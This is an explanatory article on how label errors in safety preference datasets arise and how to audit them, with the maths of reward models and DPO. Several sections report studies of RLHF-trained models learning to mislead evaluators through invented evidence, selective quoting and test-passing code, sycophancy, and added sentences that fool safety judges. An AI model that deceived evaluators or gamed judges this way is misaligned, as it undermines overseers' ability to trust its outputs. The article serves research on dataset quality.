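# Safety preference data whose label errors depend on the content being judged

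## Preference labels and the ways they can be wrong

Developers use safety preference datasets to train language models to avoid harmful answers. Each entry, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as better. For example, a prompt might ask how to open a neighbour's car without the key. One response describes a method, the other suggests ringing the neighbour, and an annotator picks the second. Training on thousands of such choices makes a model more likely to produce responses like the chosen ones and less likely to produce ones like those rejected.

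A wrong label trains the model in the wrong direction. Lyu and Rahmani (2026) point out in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* that the label in safety data decides whether a refusal or a substantive answer gets reinforced. A label based on a misread request can therefore push a model towards giving dangerous help or towards refusing harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. Every large dataset contains some wrong labels, and they do limited damage when they are few and scattered, but more when they are concentrated on one kind of content.

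### Where the pairs come from

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe one of the early large collections in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers talked to a model built by the AI company Anthropic and tried to provoke it into saying something harmful. At each turn, the worker saw two candidate responses and chose the more harmful one. The researchers largely let workers rely on their own intuition about what "harmful" meant. The base dataset holds 42,000 comparisons. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes how such pairs are used to train a scoring model that gives lower scores to more harmful responses. Training therefore lowers the score of the response the worker picked, and someone loading the data can easily reverse the labels by mistake.

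To keep safety separate from usefulness, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected separate verdicts in *PKU-SafeRLHF* on which response was more helpful and which was more harmful, along with an overall preference. Their 166,800 comparisons draw on 44,600 prompts and cover 19 categories of harm. Twenty-eight full-time annotators produced them jointly with AI annotators.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of a serious effort to collect human labels at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and notes that many newcomers use AI feedback instead. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical method. A judge model scores several candidate responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response, provided that the best score exceeds 3 and the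 two differ by at least a point. The developers also drop pairs in which one response is more than one and a half times as long as the other, so that the model does not simply learn to write longer responses. For *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a dataset for models that take images as well as text, a large model judged each pair twice, with the responses in swapped order, because judges tend to favour a response for its position. The length filter and the order swap target known biases of form, but they would not catch a judge that misreads a subtle harm the same way every time.

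### From labels to a trained model

Turning comparisons into something trainable takes a model of how preferences arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

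P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here exp is the exponential function and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95.

A reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, and its job is to estimate these hidden scores. Write R(x, y) for its estimate, y⁺ for the response that the label marks as better and y⁻ for the other. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over the dataset:

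reward-model loss = −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻))

The loss is close to zero when the model scores y⁺ far above y⁻, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the model has the order reversed. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high scores. Without a restraint the language model would drift towards odd text that happens to score well, so the objective subtracts a penalty:

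average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this expression, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ, and the positive number β sets how strongly that difference is penalized.

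Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. If r is the score, the language model that maximises the penalised objective has a known form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) cheaply, since it sums over all possible responses. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in the difference Z(x) cancels. Putting the result into the reward-model loss yields the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

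DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

The language model now serves as its own reward model. Its implicit score for a response is β times the log of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability when training began.

Both losses treat a wrong label in the same way. Let g be the score gap in favour of y⁺, the quantity inside σ. Each pair pushes g up with a weight proportional to 1 − σ(g), so the pairs that the model currently orders against their labels have the largest weights. If the model already scores the safer response 3 points higher, a correct label has a weight of 0.05 and a flipped one has a weight of 0.95, which is about twenty times as large and pushes in the opposite direction. Correct labels normally offset this because they outnumber wrong ones. Consider a group of pairs that the model cannot tell apart, and let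 q be the share of their labels that favour the safer response. If g now stands for the gap in favour of that response, the two effects balance when q(1 − σ(g)) = (1 − q)σ(g), that is, when σ(g) = q. With enough data and training, the model's preference for the safer response therefore matches the share of labels that favour it.

### Flips and the flip rate

An auditor counts label errors by comparing each recorded label with a reference label, which the auditor treats as correct. The reference label might be the verdict of experts who apply a written policy, and choosing a good one is part of the audit. A flip is a recorded label that reverses the reference label, and the flip rate of a pair, e, is the probability of a flip.

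Let p be the clean preference probability, the chance that correct labels favour y₁ over y₂. A recorded label can favour y₁ in two ways. Either the correct label favours y₁ and no flip occurs, which has probability (1 − e)p, or the correct label favours y₂ and a flip reverses it, which has probability e(1 − p). Adding the two gives the noisy preference probability:

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

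The right-hand form shows that errors multiply the distance from an even split by 1 − 2e. If correct labels favour the safer response 90% of the time, a flip rate of 5% lowers the recorded figure to 86%. At a flip rate of 50%, the labels show no preference. At 60%, the recorded figure is 42%, so the labels favour the more harmful response. A kind of pair on which more than half of the labels are wrong is called a majority-wrong region, and there the pulls described above balance at a preference for the wrong response.

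Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use this formula with a single flip rate for every pair, which they assume to be below one half, so no majority-wrong region can exist. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, keep the formula but let the rate vary between pairs, because they see no justification for treating mistakes as independent of the content being judged. That seems right, but they describe flips as happening only when distraction or tampering corrupts a true preference the annotator has already formed. This leaves out annotators who sincerely prefer a harmful answer because it is persuasive, and whose labels are still flips when measured against a safety policy.

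### Uniform, content-dependent and directional errors

Under uniform noise, every pair's label has the same chance of being flipped. For example, a labelling page might save the wrong button on 3% of clicks, whether the text is a bomb recipe or a rude joke. The errors then carry no information about the text.

Under content-dependent noise, the flip rate varies with the prompt and the responses. The literature calls this instance-dependent noise. For example, an annotator without medical training may do little better than guess when comparing two long answers about combining prescription drugs, one of which contains a dangerous dose. The same annotator almost never errs when one response is an open threat. Xu and colleagues name length as one cause of this variation, since longer responses take more effort to read.

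Directional errors are content-dependent errors that favour one type of response and are rare in the other direction, unlike those of the annotator who guesses about drug doses. Suppose one response is a warm, well-argued message that encourages a user to stop eating for a week, and the other is a flat warning against it. Annotators may often choose the first. If the warm message were the safe one and the flat message the harmful one, hardly any annotators would choose wrongly. The formula therefore needs two flip rates for such a pair. If a is the flip rate when y₁ is the correct choice and b is the flip rate when y₂ is, the probability that y₁ is recorded as the preferred response is (1 − a)p + b(1 − p). Setting a and b both equal to e gives the earlier formula.

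Real annotators make errors that depend on the content being judged. Bai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A link looks like evidence, and the researchers did not expect the workers to do much fact-checking. AI annotators have their own biases. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, compared GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts with consolidated human verdicts on 200 responses. The two agreed on 93%, but 13 of the 14 disagreements were unsafe responses that the model had passed as safe. In that sample, the model missed about 12% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 1% of the safe ones.

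### What looks like an error and is not

Some preference labels look wrong only because they are read as safety labels. As Lambert stresses, a chosen response is only the better of two, so the less harmful of two harmful responses can be chosen correctly. Kumar and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini over two standard datasets and found that 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe, while 87.2% of the rejected responses in Anthropic's data were safe. They describe the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as effectively inverted, but their own figures support a milder reading. GPT-4o-mini judged only 2.1% of the rejected responses in PKU-SafeRLHF safe, so by its verdicts an unsafe response was chosen over a safe one in at most 2.1% of the pairs. In Anthropic's data, where many comparisons concern helpfulness, the limit is 6.6%, because the model judged that share of the chosen responses unsafe.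 Some pairs within these limits may well be true flips. In one PKU-SafeRLHF pair about avoiding payment for petrol, the chosen response offers a tip on hiding the number plate and the rejected one offers nothing. But a dataset can be unsuitable for teaching a model what is safe even if it contains few flips.

A near-tie is a pair of responses that barely differ in what the label is meant to record. The clean preference probability p is then close to one half, and careful annotators split about evenly without anyone making a mistake. Dataset builders handle near-ties in different ways. Bai and colleagues let workers state how strongly they preferred a response and discarded the weakest preferences. Lyu and Rahmani's system sorts responses into five ranked verdicts and issues no label when both responses get the same rank. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*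 (2026) instead instructs an AI annotator to choose the more harmless response, or the more helpful one if the two are equally harmless. That rule produces a label for every pair, but some of the "safety" labels carry no information about safety.

The share of such labels can be large. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinicians' safety ratings of medical answers with votes on which answer was better overall. On harmlessness, the preferred answer was rated lower than the other answer in 4.0% of cases and lower or the same in 46.0%, so about 42% of cases were ties. Someone who counted all 46.0% as errors would overstate the contradictions more than tenfold and look for a fix the data do not need.

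Disagreements about values are harder to dismiss as errors. If a novelist asks how a character might pick a lock, two thoughtful people can read both responses carefully and prefer different ones because they weigh the story against the risk differently. *VariErr NLI* (2024), a study of labels for logical relations between sentences, separates errors from legitimate variation by having annotators explain their labels and later judge whether the explanations are valid. It counts a label as an error if its explanation fails, and accepts conflicting labels if their explanations are sound. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) makes a similar distinction, reserving "error" for causes such as carelessness, misread instructions or a faulty interface. It cites a finding that annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two general preference datasets, and that error alone explained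 fewer than a quarter of those cases.

Annotators also disagree about safety. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared AI annotators on BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and every pair gave conflicting verdicts on 10% to 20% of the samples. Human annotators may well disagree more. Bai and colleagues measured only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Each of these figures mixes mistakes with near-ties and differences of principle, so none is a flip rate. Once a written policy decides the lock-picking question, a label that goes against the policy counts as a flip, even though the annotator made no slip. Because disagreement has these different sources, the labels alone may not be enough to determine the flip rate. If 60% of annotators favour one response, the formula fits a close call with no errors (p = 0.6, e =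 0) exactly as well as a clear case with many errors (p = 1, e = 0.4).

### Ten thousand pairs

A hypothetical dataset of 10,000 pairs shows why it matters where label errors fall. Each pair has one safe and one harmful response, and the reference label always favours the safe one. In 9,000 pairs the harm is plain, and annotators mislabel 5% of them. In the other 1,000 the harmful response is persuasively written, and annotators mislabel 60%. The dataset therefore has 1,050 wrong labels (10.5%), with 450 in the plain pairs and 600 in the persuasive ones.

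A model that can distinguish persuasive harms from plain ones, but has no information about which labels within each kind are wrong, learns to prefer the safe response at the rate recorded in the labels for that kind. If that rate is q, the score gap g in favour of the safe response satisfies σ(g) = q. The last column of the table shows the result when the same number of wrong labels is spread evenly over all pairs.

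| | Plain harms | Persuasive harms | Errors spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong labels | 450 (5%) | 600 (60%) | 1,050 (10.5%) |
| Labels favouring the safe response | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
| Score gap after training | +2.94 | −0.41 | +2.14 |
| Pairs the model orders correctly | 9,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

When errors are evenly spread, the model is underconfident but orders every pair correctly. When they are concentrated, it orders 90% of the pairs correctly, and the 10% it gets wrong are all the pairs with persuasive harms. Collecting more labels in the same way would not help, because the proportion of wrong labels for each kind of harm would stay the same. A model that could not distinguish blunt from persuasive harms would do better, because 89.5% of all labels favor the safe response and it would learn to prefer safe responses throughout. But a language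 model is very likely to pick up the difference between blunt and persuasive prose.

DPO magnifies a gap of −0.41 by dividing it by β, which Kumar and colleagues set to 0.1. At the balance point, the model's odds of producing the persuasive harmful response rather than the safe one would be about 58 times what they were before training. Real training runs usually stop before that point, so the figure is more a guide to direction and scale than a forecast.

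The usual check, which measures agreement with recorded labels on pairs held back from training, would not reveal the flaw either. The flawed model agrees with 95% of the labels on plain harms and 60% of those on persuasive harms, or 91.5% overall. A model that ordered every pair correctly would agree with only 89.5% overall.

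## Where annotators go wrong on safety content

The error rates in that example, 5% for plain harms and 60% for persuasive ones, are hypothetical. To measure real ones, someone would have to sort a dataset by kind of harm and have experts relabel a random sample of each kind. The closest studies measure something slightly different. Some compare people's votes with their own safety scores or count how often people contradict themselves. Others test whether a persuasive answer can fool a reader, or use an AI model to look for mistakes in human labels.

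### Clinicians' votes and clinicians' scores

The best figures on expert annotators come from medicine. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries judged answers by 13 AI models to clinical questions. In each comparison, a clinician read two answers without knowing which models wrote them, chose the better one, and scored both from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. A negative score meant the answer could mislead or endanger someone. Of the 26,804 votes collected, 5,168 included the scores needed to compare preference with safety.

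The preferred answer scored lower on harmlessness in 4.0% of those comparisons, and lower or the same in 46.0%. For accuracy, the figures are 2.1% and 39.0%. In 19.8% of the comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria. When the two answers differed on harmlessness, clinicians voted for the less harmless one about 7% of the time.

These numbers support two views of label errors. The milder one is that most labels that look wrong come from near-ties. When two answers are about equally safe, a vote for either does little damage and only dilutes the more informative votes. The more worrying one is based on the 4.0% of cases where a clinician chose an answer despite scoring it as more dangerous. If clinicians chose those answers for a trait they share, such as length or a confident tone, then the errors consistently favor that trait and a model can learn them.

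The researchers tested what predicts a vote using McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 when a model predicts no better than guessing and approaches 1 as its predictions become perfect. The harmlessness and accuracy scores alone reached 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness reached 0.588, and all the features together reached 0.731. The researchers conclude that surface features outweigh safety, but the difference is small, and it is odd to call completeness a surface feature of medical advice, because an answer that omits a warning sign is less safe. The combined figure is also far below the sum of the separate ones, so the two sets of features overlap heavily.

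Length is a more plausible source of error. Preferred answers tended to be longer, and clinicians gave failing harmlessness scores to 49.7% of long answers but only 22.6% of short ones. But hard cases probably get longer answers, so length may not have misled anyone. The influence of presentation also varied by field. The three surface features accounted for 66.4% of the explained preference in urology and 51.7% across all fields, which suggests that votes follow safety less closely on some subjects than on others.

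The 4.0% is not a flip rate, partly because the platform asked clinicians for the better answer, and a clinician can sensibly prefer a much more useful answer that is slightly less safe. More importantly, the vote and the scores come from the same person. A clinician who overlooks a dangerous dose will score the answer as safe and vote for it, so comparing the vote with the scores will show no contradiction. The study therefore counts votes for less safe answers only when the clinician noticed the harm.

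### Scores that change with the wording

Annotators also contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, where they rate how harmful a prompt is. Both datasets use scales up to 100. The researchers paired similar items that the same person had rated and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

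The PRISM figure makes the problem look more common than it is. Across all annotators, only 136 of the 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. The two figures can differ this much when many annotators contribute only one or two pairs each. Much of the material has nothing to do with safety. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which an annotator had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and attributed 25 of them to the annotator having no real opinion. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. If scores like these are noise, they do little harm to a model trained on them.

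The PluriHarms results are harder to dismiss, although they rest on just seven pairs of prompts. Three of those pairs ask for the same thing in different words, and in 16.7% of 281 observations the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the request. If the two prompts are equivalent, at least one of those scores must be wrong. Comparing scores in this way can reveal that an error exists, but not which score is wrong. It would also miss the errors of an annotator who underrates every technical danger, because that annotator's scores would be consistent.

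The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that unstable judgements lean towards permissiveness. They may be right, but part of the effect could come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything above 90 has no room to be inconsistent by 15 points and so will count as both strict and reliable. Screening out inconsistent annotators in advance looks difficult, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

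An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that many preferences are weak. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. On four trials each, the explanation page secretly swapped in the response they had rejected. Participants failed to notice in 91% of the 200 trials, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. Their choices matched the existing labels in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset (HH) only 56.1% of the time. The results fit the near-tie view fairly well, since people are more likely to defend the opposite choice when they had little reason to prefer either response. The experiment does not show that the original choices were wrong.

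### Answers that persuade

Errors are directional only if something attracts annotators to the wrong response, and training a model on human approval can make wrong responses more attractive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, then tested whether people could still tell right answers from wrong ones. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to check an answer and its supporting argument against a long passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

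Training made the models more convincing but hardly more correct. In the reading task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. With a reward model built from public votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In programming, the rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. Although nobody had instructed them to deceive, the trained models had learned tactics such as inventing evidence, quoting selectively and writing programs that passed simple tests.

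The reading result is the clearest sign that majority-wrong regions can exist in human judgements. Each question had two possible answers, and evaluators accepted 65% of the wrong ones, which is worse than chance. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than anyone can read closely in three minutes, and evaluators with more time would presumably have done better. They also judged single answers, and none of the material concerned safety. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a much simpler case, in which evaluators watching a video sometimes approved a robot hand that had only moved in front of a ball, because the hand seemed to be holding the ball.

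Later work confirms that models can argue people into mistakes, at least when that is the aim. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), deceptive persuasion by two models lowered participants' accuracy by 15.1 and 17.5 percentage points. The participants were answering questions, not labelling pairs, but an annotator who compares a well-argued harmful response with a curt safe one faces much the same pressure.

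Flattery may also attract annotators. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic responses, which affirm whatever the user believes or has done, about 9% higher in quality than other responses. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% then chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

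Preference datasets reward flattery inconsistently. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred ones contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but did not differ on two other measures of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) regraded responses from Chatbot Arena, HH and a third dataset, taking into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Ties were common, and the strongest preferences for agreement often occurred where agreement was appropriate. An annotator who picks the agreeable response is therefore often correct. That choice is dangerous only when the user is wrong or is planning something harmful, and averages over a whole dataset tend to hide those conversations.

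Some harms are hard to see without training. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts with crowdworkers on supportive conversations. In 48% of the conversations where experts found a response dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. One crowdworker was enough to count, so this is far from a 48% error rate. Still, a crowdworker who mistakes a dismissive reply for a kind one could easily prefer it when the user is in distress. Expertise doesn't guarantee that annotators will resist attractive answers either, since the votes in *Preferred, Not Safer* came from clinicians.

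### Audits of public datasets

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched the 160,800 training pairs in the HH data for labels that a language model rated unlikely or that conflicted with the labels on similar pairs, and flagged 8,500. An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most. It judged the flagged label wrong in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for pairs picked at random.

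Some of the labelling errors are serious. In one pair from the test data, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether it is safe to drive. The preferred response suggests trying it out first, and the rejected one recommends a bus or offers to call a car. Other faults include invented facts, needless evasion of harmless questions and responses that break off in mid-sentence. The researchers also audited HelpSteer2, a dataset of helpfulness scores, and found that one reply full of research papers nobody could trace had received top marks, while another with similar inventions had received 1 out of 4. They suggest that raters may reward fluent, well-formatted fabrication, much as Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded web links that did not work.

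Errors in HH are unevenly spread, but the audit does not show that they are concentrated in subtle or persuasive harms, because it grouped pairs by how suspicious their labels looked and did not report an error rate for each kind of content. The verdicts are also unreliable. Three AI models from different companies examined the same 448 pairs of test records and found contradictions in 38.4%, 35.0% and 25.2% of them. All three gave the same verdict on only 48% of the pairs. Gemini judged 191 test labels to be wrong, and the other two models agreed on only 38 of those.

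Song and colleagues trained a model on all the HH labels with DPO and checked how often it preferred the response that the label favoured. It did so for 71% of a clean sample and 41% of the labels that Gemini had found faulty. The model mostly preferred the opposite of the faulty labels, presumably because correct labels on similar pairs outweighed them or because it already leaned that way. This is expected if wrong labels are a minority among similar pairs, so it favours the milder view. But an audit that searches for labels at odds with their neighbours will naturally find errors of that sort. In a region where most labels are wrong, the same search would pick out the correct ones.

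*RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on the human labels in HH, found that it disagreed with 25% of them, and reversed those labels. A language model trained on the reversed labels did better, so many of the original labels were probably wrong. But the 25% must also include close calls and the reward model's own mistakes. And where most of the labels in one part of the data are wrong, a reward model trained on them will tend to agree with the errors.

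In two other widely used datasets, much of the apparent error comes from differences in definition. BeaverTails labels a question and its answer together. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that an alarming question can therefore carry a "safe" label if the answer removes the risk, and a judge that reacts only to the question will disagree with that label. Kumar and colleagues counted many unsafe chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, but a chosen response only had to be the better of two. Neither comparison is strong evidence of how often annotators make mistakes.

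### AI judges and style

The evidence for directional errors is much stronger for AI annotators, because researchers can change a response's style without changing its content and see whether the verdict changes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judge models from 2023 and 2024 on 2,303 pairs of responses covering misinformation, self-harm and three other kinds of harm. In one test, the judge compared a response with the same response with an apology added at the start. The two are equally safe, yet nine of the 11 judges favoured the apologetic version, by margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. One judge favoured the original by 49 points, and another was almost unaffected.

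The effect is smaller when the responses differ in content. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also took pairs written by two different models and added apologies to one model's responses, which changed that model's win rate by at most 15 points. The order in which the judge saw the responses mattered more, with shifts of up to 29 points. Style seems to decide the verdict mainly when content does not, so the bias is likely to be strongest on near-ties. Using a panel of judges reduced the problem but did not remove it.

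In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on eight automated judges, using 600 replies, half of them harmful and half refusals. They added fixed sentences before or after each reply without changing the reply itself, so any change of verdict would reveal an error by the judge. Most judges' verdicts barely changed. In the worst case, an added sentence turned 19.9% of one judge's correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones, while the same sentence flipped 0.3% to 8.3% for the other AI judges. A different sentence made a widely available safety filter miss 12.3% of the harmful replies it had previously caught.

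These errors are concentrated in certain kinds of content. The judge with the 19.9% failure rate failed 46% of the time on disinformation and 44% on sexual content, but none of its 17 correct verdicts on malware changed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an extra sentence blends into harmful prose more easily than into computer code. The categories are small, so the percentages are rough, but uniform noise would be very unlikely to produce both 46% and 0%. Asking the judge about each reply three times and taking the majority verdict lowered the overall failure rate only to 18.2%. Stricter instructions telling the same model to grade only the harmful content cut it to 1.7%.

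People may be less vulnerable to this kind of trick. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), rewriting responses in the style of a story led AI judges to pass more unsafe ones but had almost no effect on human judgements. A developer who replaces crowdworkers with an AI judge may therefore exchange one set of content-dependent errors for another. AI judges also differ in which subjects they flag. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found that the safety model ShieldGemma flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than two other judges did, and more about explosives and chemical weapons. The judges' disagreement therefore depends on content, but a reference label is needed to tell which judge is wrong.

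### Whether near-ties are harmless

Annotators who disagree about safety often differ only slightly. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), two or more people rated each of 225 prompts on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. When they disagreed, they were usually one step apart. Even so, 27.5% of prompts switched between safe and harmful on relabelling, because a single step can cross the line between them. A high rate of disagreement on two-way labels is therefore weak evidence of serious error.

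The milder view also holds only if label errors on near-ties do little damage, and Wu's reward-model experiments seem to contradict that. Wu trained two reward models on HH data, each with 30% of the labels reversed. Reversing labels on the pairs with the widest margins between the two responses left most of the reward signal intact, but reversing them on the pairs with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed it. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs are far more damaging than the same number of errors on clear ones.

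The experiment does not quite match what happens on a near-tie, however. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which made the close calls an extreme case of a region where most labels are wrong. On a true tie, evenly split labels correctly teach the model to be indifferent. Wu's result does show that a reward model learns much of what it knows from close calls, so near-ties are harmless only if no consistent bias decides their labels.

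When two answers tie on harmlessness, something else often decides the label. The clinicians had to choose even then, and they tended to vote for the longer answer. AI judges preferred an apology when the responses differed only in style. None of these labels ranks a harmful answer above a safe one, but a model trained on thousands of them may learn to favour the style even in pairs where the response that has it is the dangerous one. Near-ties and directional errors are therefore less separate than the two views suggest.

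Most of the apparent errors in human labels look like close calls, weak preferences or differences of definition. The evidence that a minority are serious comes mainly from AI judges and from the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, neither of which examined human labels on safety data. The audits of HH found no kind of content on which most labels were wrong, but their methods were poorly suited to finding one. Such content could exist even when the overall error rate is low. In the clinical study, the 4.0% of votes that were contradictory amounts to about 206 comparisons. If these were spread evenly, every kind of question would have a rate near 4%. If they all fell on one kind of question that made up 5% of the data, or about 258 comparisons, about four out of five votes on that kind would favour the less safe answer.

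## Auditing a dataset for concentrated errors

An audit for concentrated errors has to measure the error rate separately for each kind of content. The auditor chooses a reference label, sorts the pairs by content and draws a random sample from each group. People then relabel the samples without seeing the recorded labels, and the auditor compares error rates across the groups. A poor reference label or badly drawn groups can hide concentrated errors, however large the sample.

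### Choosing the reference label

An expert's verdict is the natural standard for checking labels, but experts may disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to use a shared rubric to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a coefficient that reaches 1 when scores match perfectly, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm. Some psychiatrists consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described different clinical philosophies, which stressed safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context.

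Three psychiatrists cannot represent their profession, but the result is a reason not to rely on one expert. An auditor who hired only one of them would partly measure how far annotators depart from that psychiatrist's philosophy. It is safer to first write a policy that settles such differences in philosophy, and then have at least two experts apply it independently.

The experts' agreement with each other needs careful reporting too. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), two graders working blind agreed on 82.8% of their verdicts about whether a medical AI's answer was harmful. But their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.22:

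kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given these figures, chance alone would have produced about 78% agreement. In nearly all the disputed cases, the first grader saw harm and the second did not, mostly in garbled or evasive replies in Hausa to someone describing an emergency. The rubric did not cover such replies. The researchers later settled the disputed labels but rightly do not count them as evidence of reliability. An auditor in this position should amend the rubric and test it on fresh pairs.

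Agreement between experts is also a fairer standard for judging annotators, and *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* recommends using it. If two experts agree on only 85% of pairs of a given kind, annotators who agree with an expert on 83% are doing about as well as a second expert would.

### Carelessness, ambiguity and values

An annotator may disagree with the reference label because they were careless, because the policy is ambiguous, or because they hold different values. Better training helps only with carelessness. An ambiguous policy needs rewriting, and a conflict of values needs a decision about whose view the model should follow.

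*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* builds a model of each annotator's safety policy. The researchers used an AI model to mark which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, each text contains. They then fitted a simple model to each annotator's past verdicts. One version consists of rules of the form "unsafe if the text contains both A and B". Because all the models use the same concepts, an auditor can compare two annotators and see which rules differ. In a trial with two simulated annotators, one told to ignore weapons and the other to ignore drugs, the comparison recovered this difference.

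The researchers also applied the method to DICES, a set of 350 conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. They compared each person's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some annotators had misread the instructions and condemned conversations in which only the user behaved badly, although their task was to judge the AI's reply. Others had condemned replies that changed the subject or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, and the policy did not clearly address such replies. Demographic groups also differed, for instance over whether an AI may gently change the subject when a user insists that the Earth is flat. The models identify what people disagree about, but someone still has to read the examples to decide which explanation fits.

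The method needs some changes to find overlooked harms. The three patterns that the researchers traced to misread instructions or an unclear policy all involve annotators who were stricter than the experts. If an annotator misses a kind of harm, their model would lack a rule that the experts' model contains, so the auditor must also look for missing rules. The concepts must cover persuasive tone as well as subject matter. On one public dataset, the rule-based version of the models reproduced only 47% to 78% of five AI annotators' "unsafe" verdicts, so the models are more useful for deciding where to look than for measuring an error rate.

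### Drawing the strata and seeding known answers

A stratum is a group of pairs defined by content. Useful divisions include the type of harm, whether the text states the harm or only implies it, how persuasive each response is, and whether judging it takes specialist knowledge. Auditors can choose strata based on what is known about the content that misleads annotators, but they should not use the recorded labels. Suppose an auditor sorted the 1,000 persuasive pairs in the 10,000-pair example by whether the recorded label favours the harmful response. One group would contain only the 600 wrong labels and the other only the 400 correct ones, so neither would give the flip rate of 60%.

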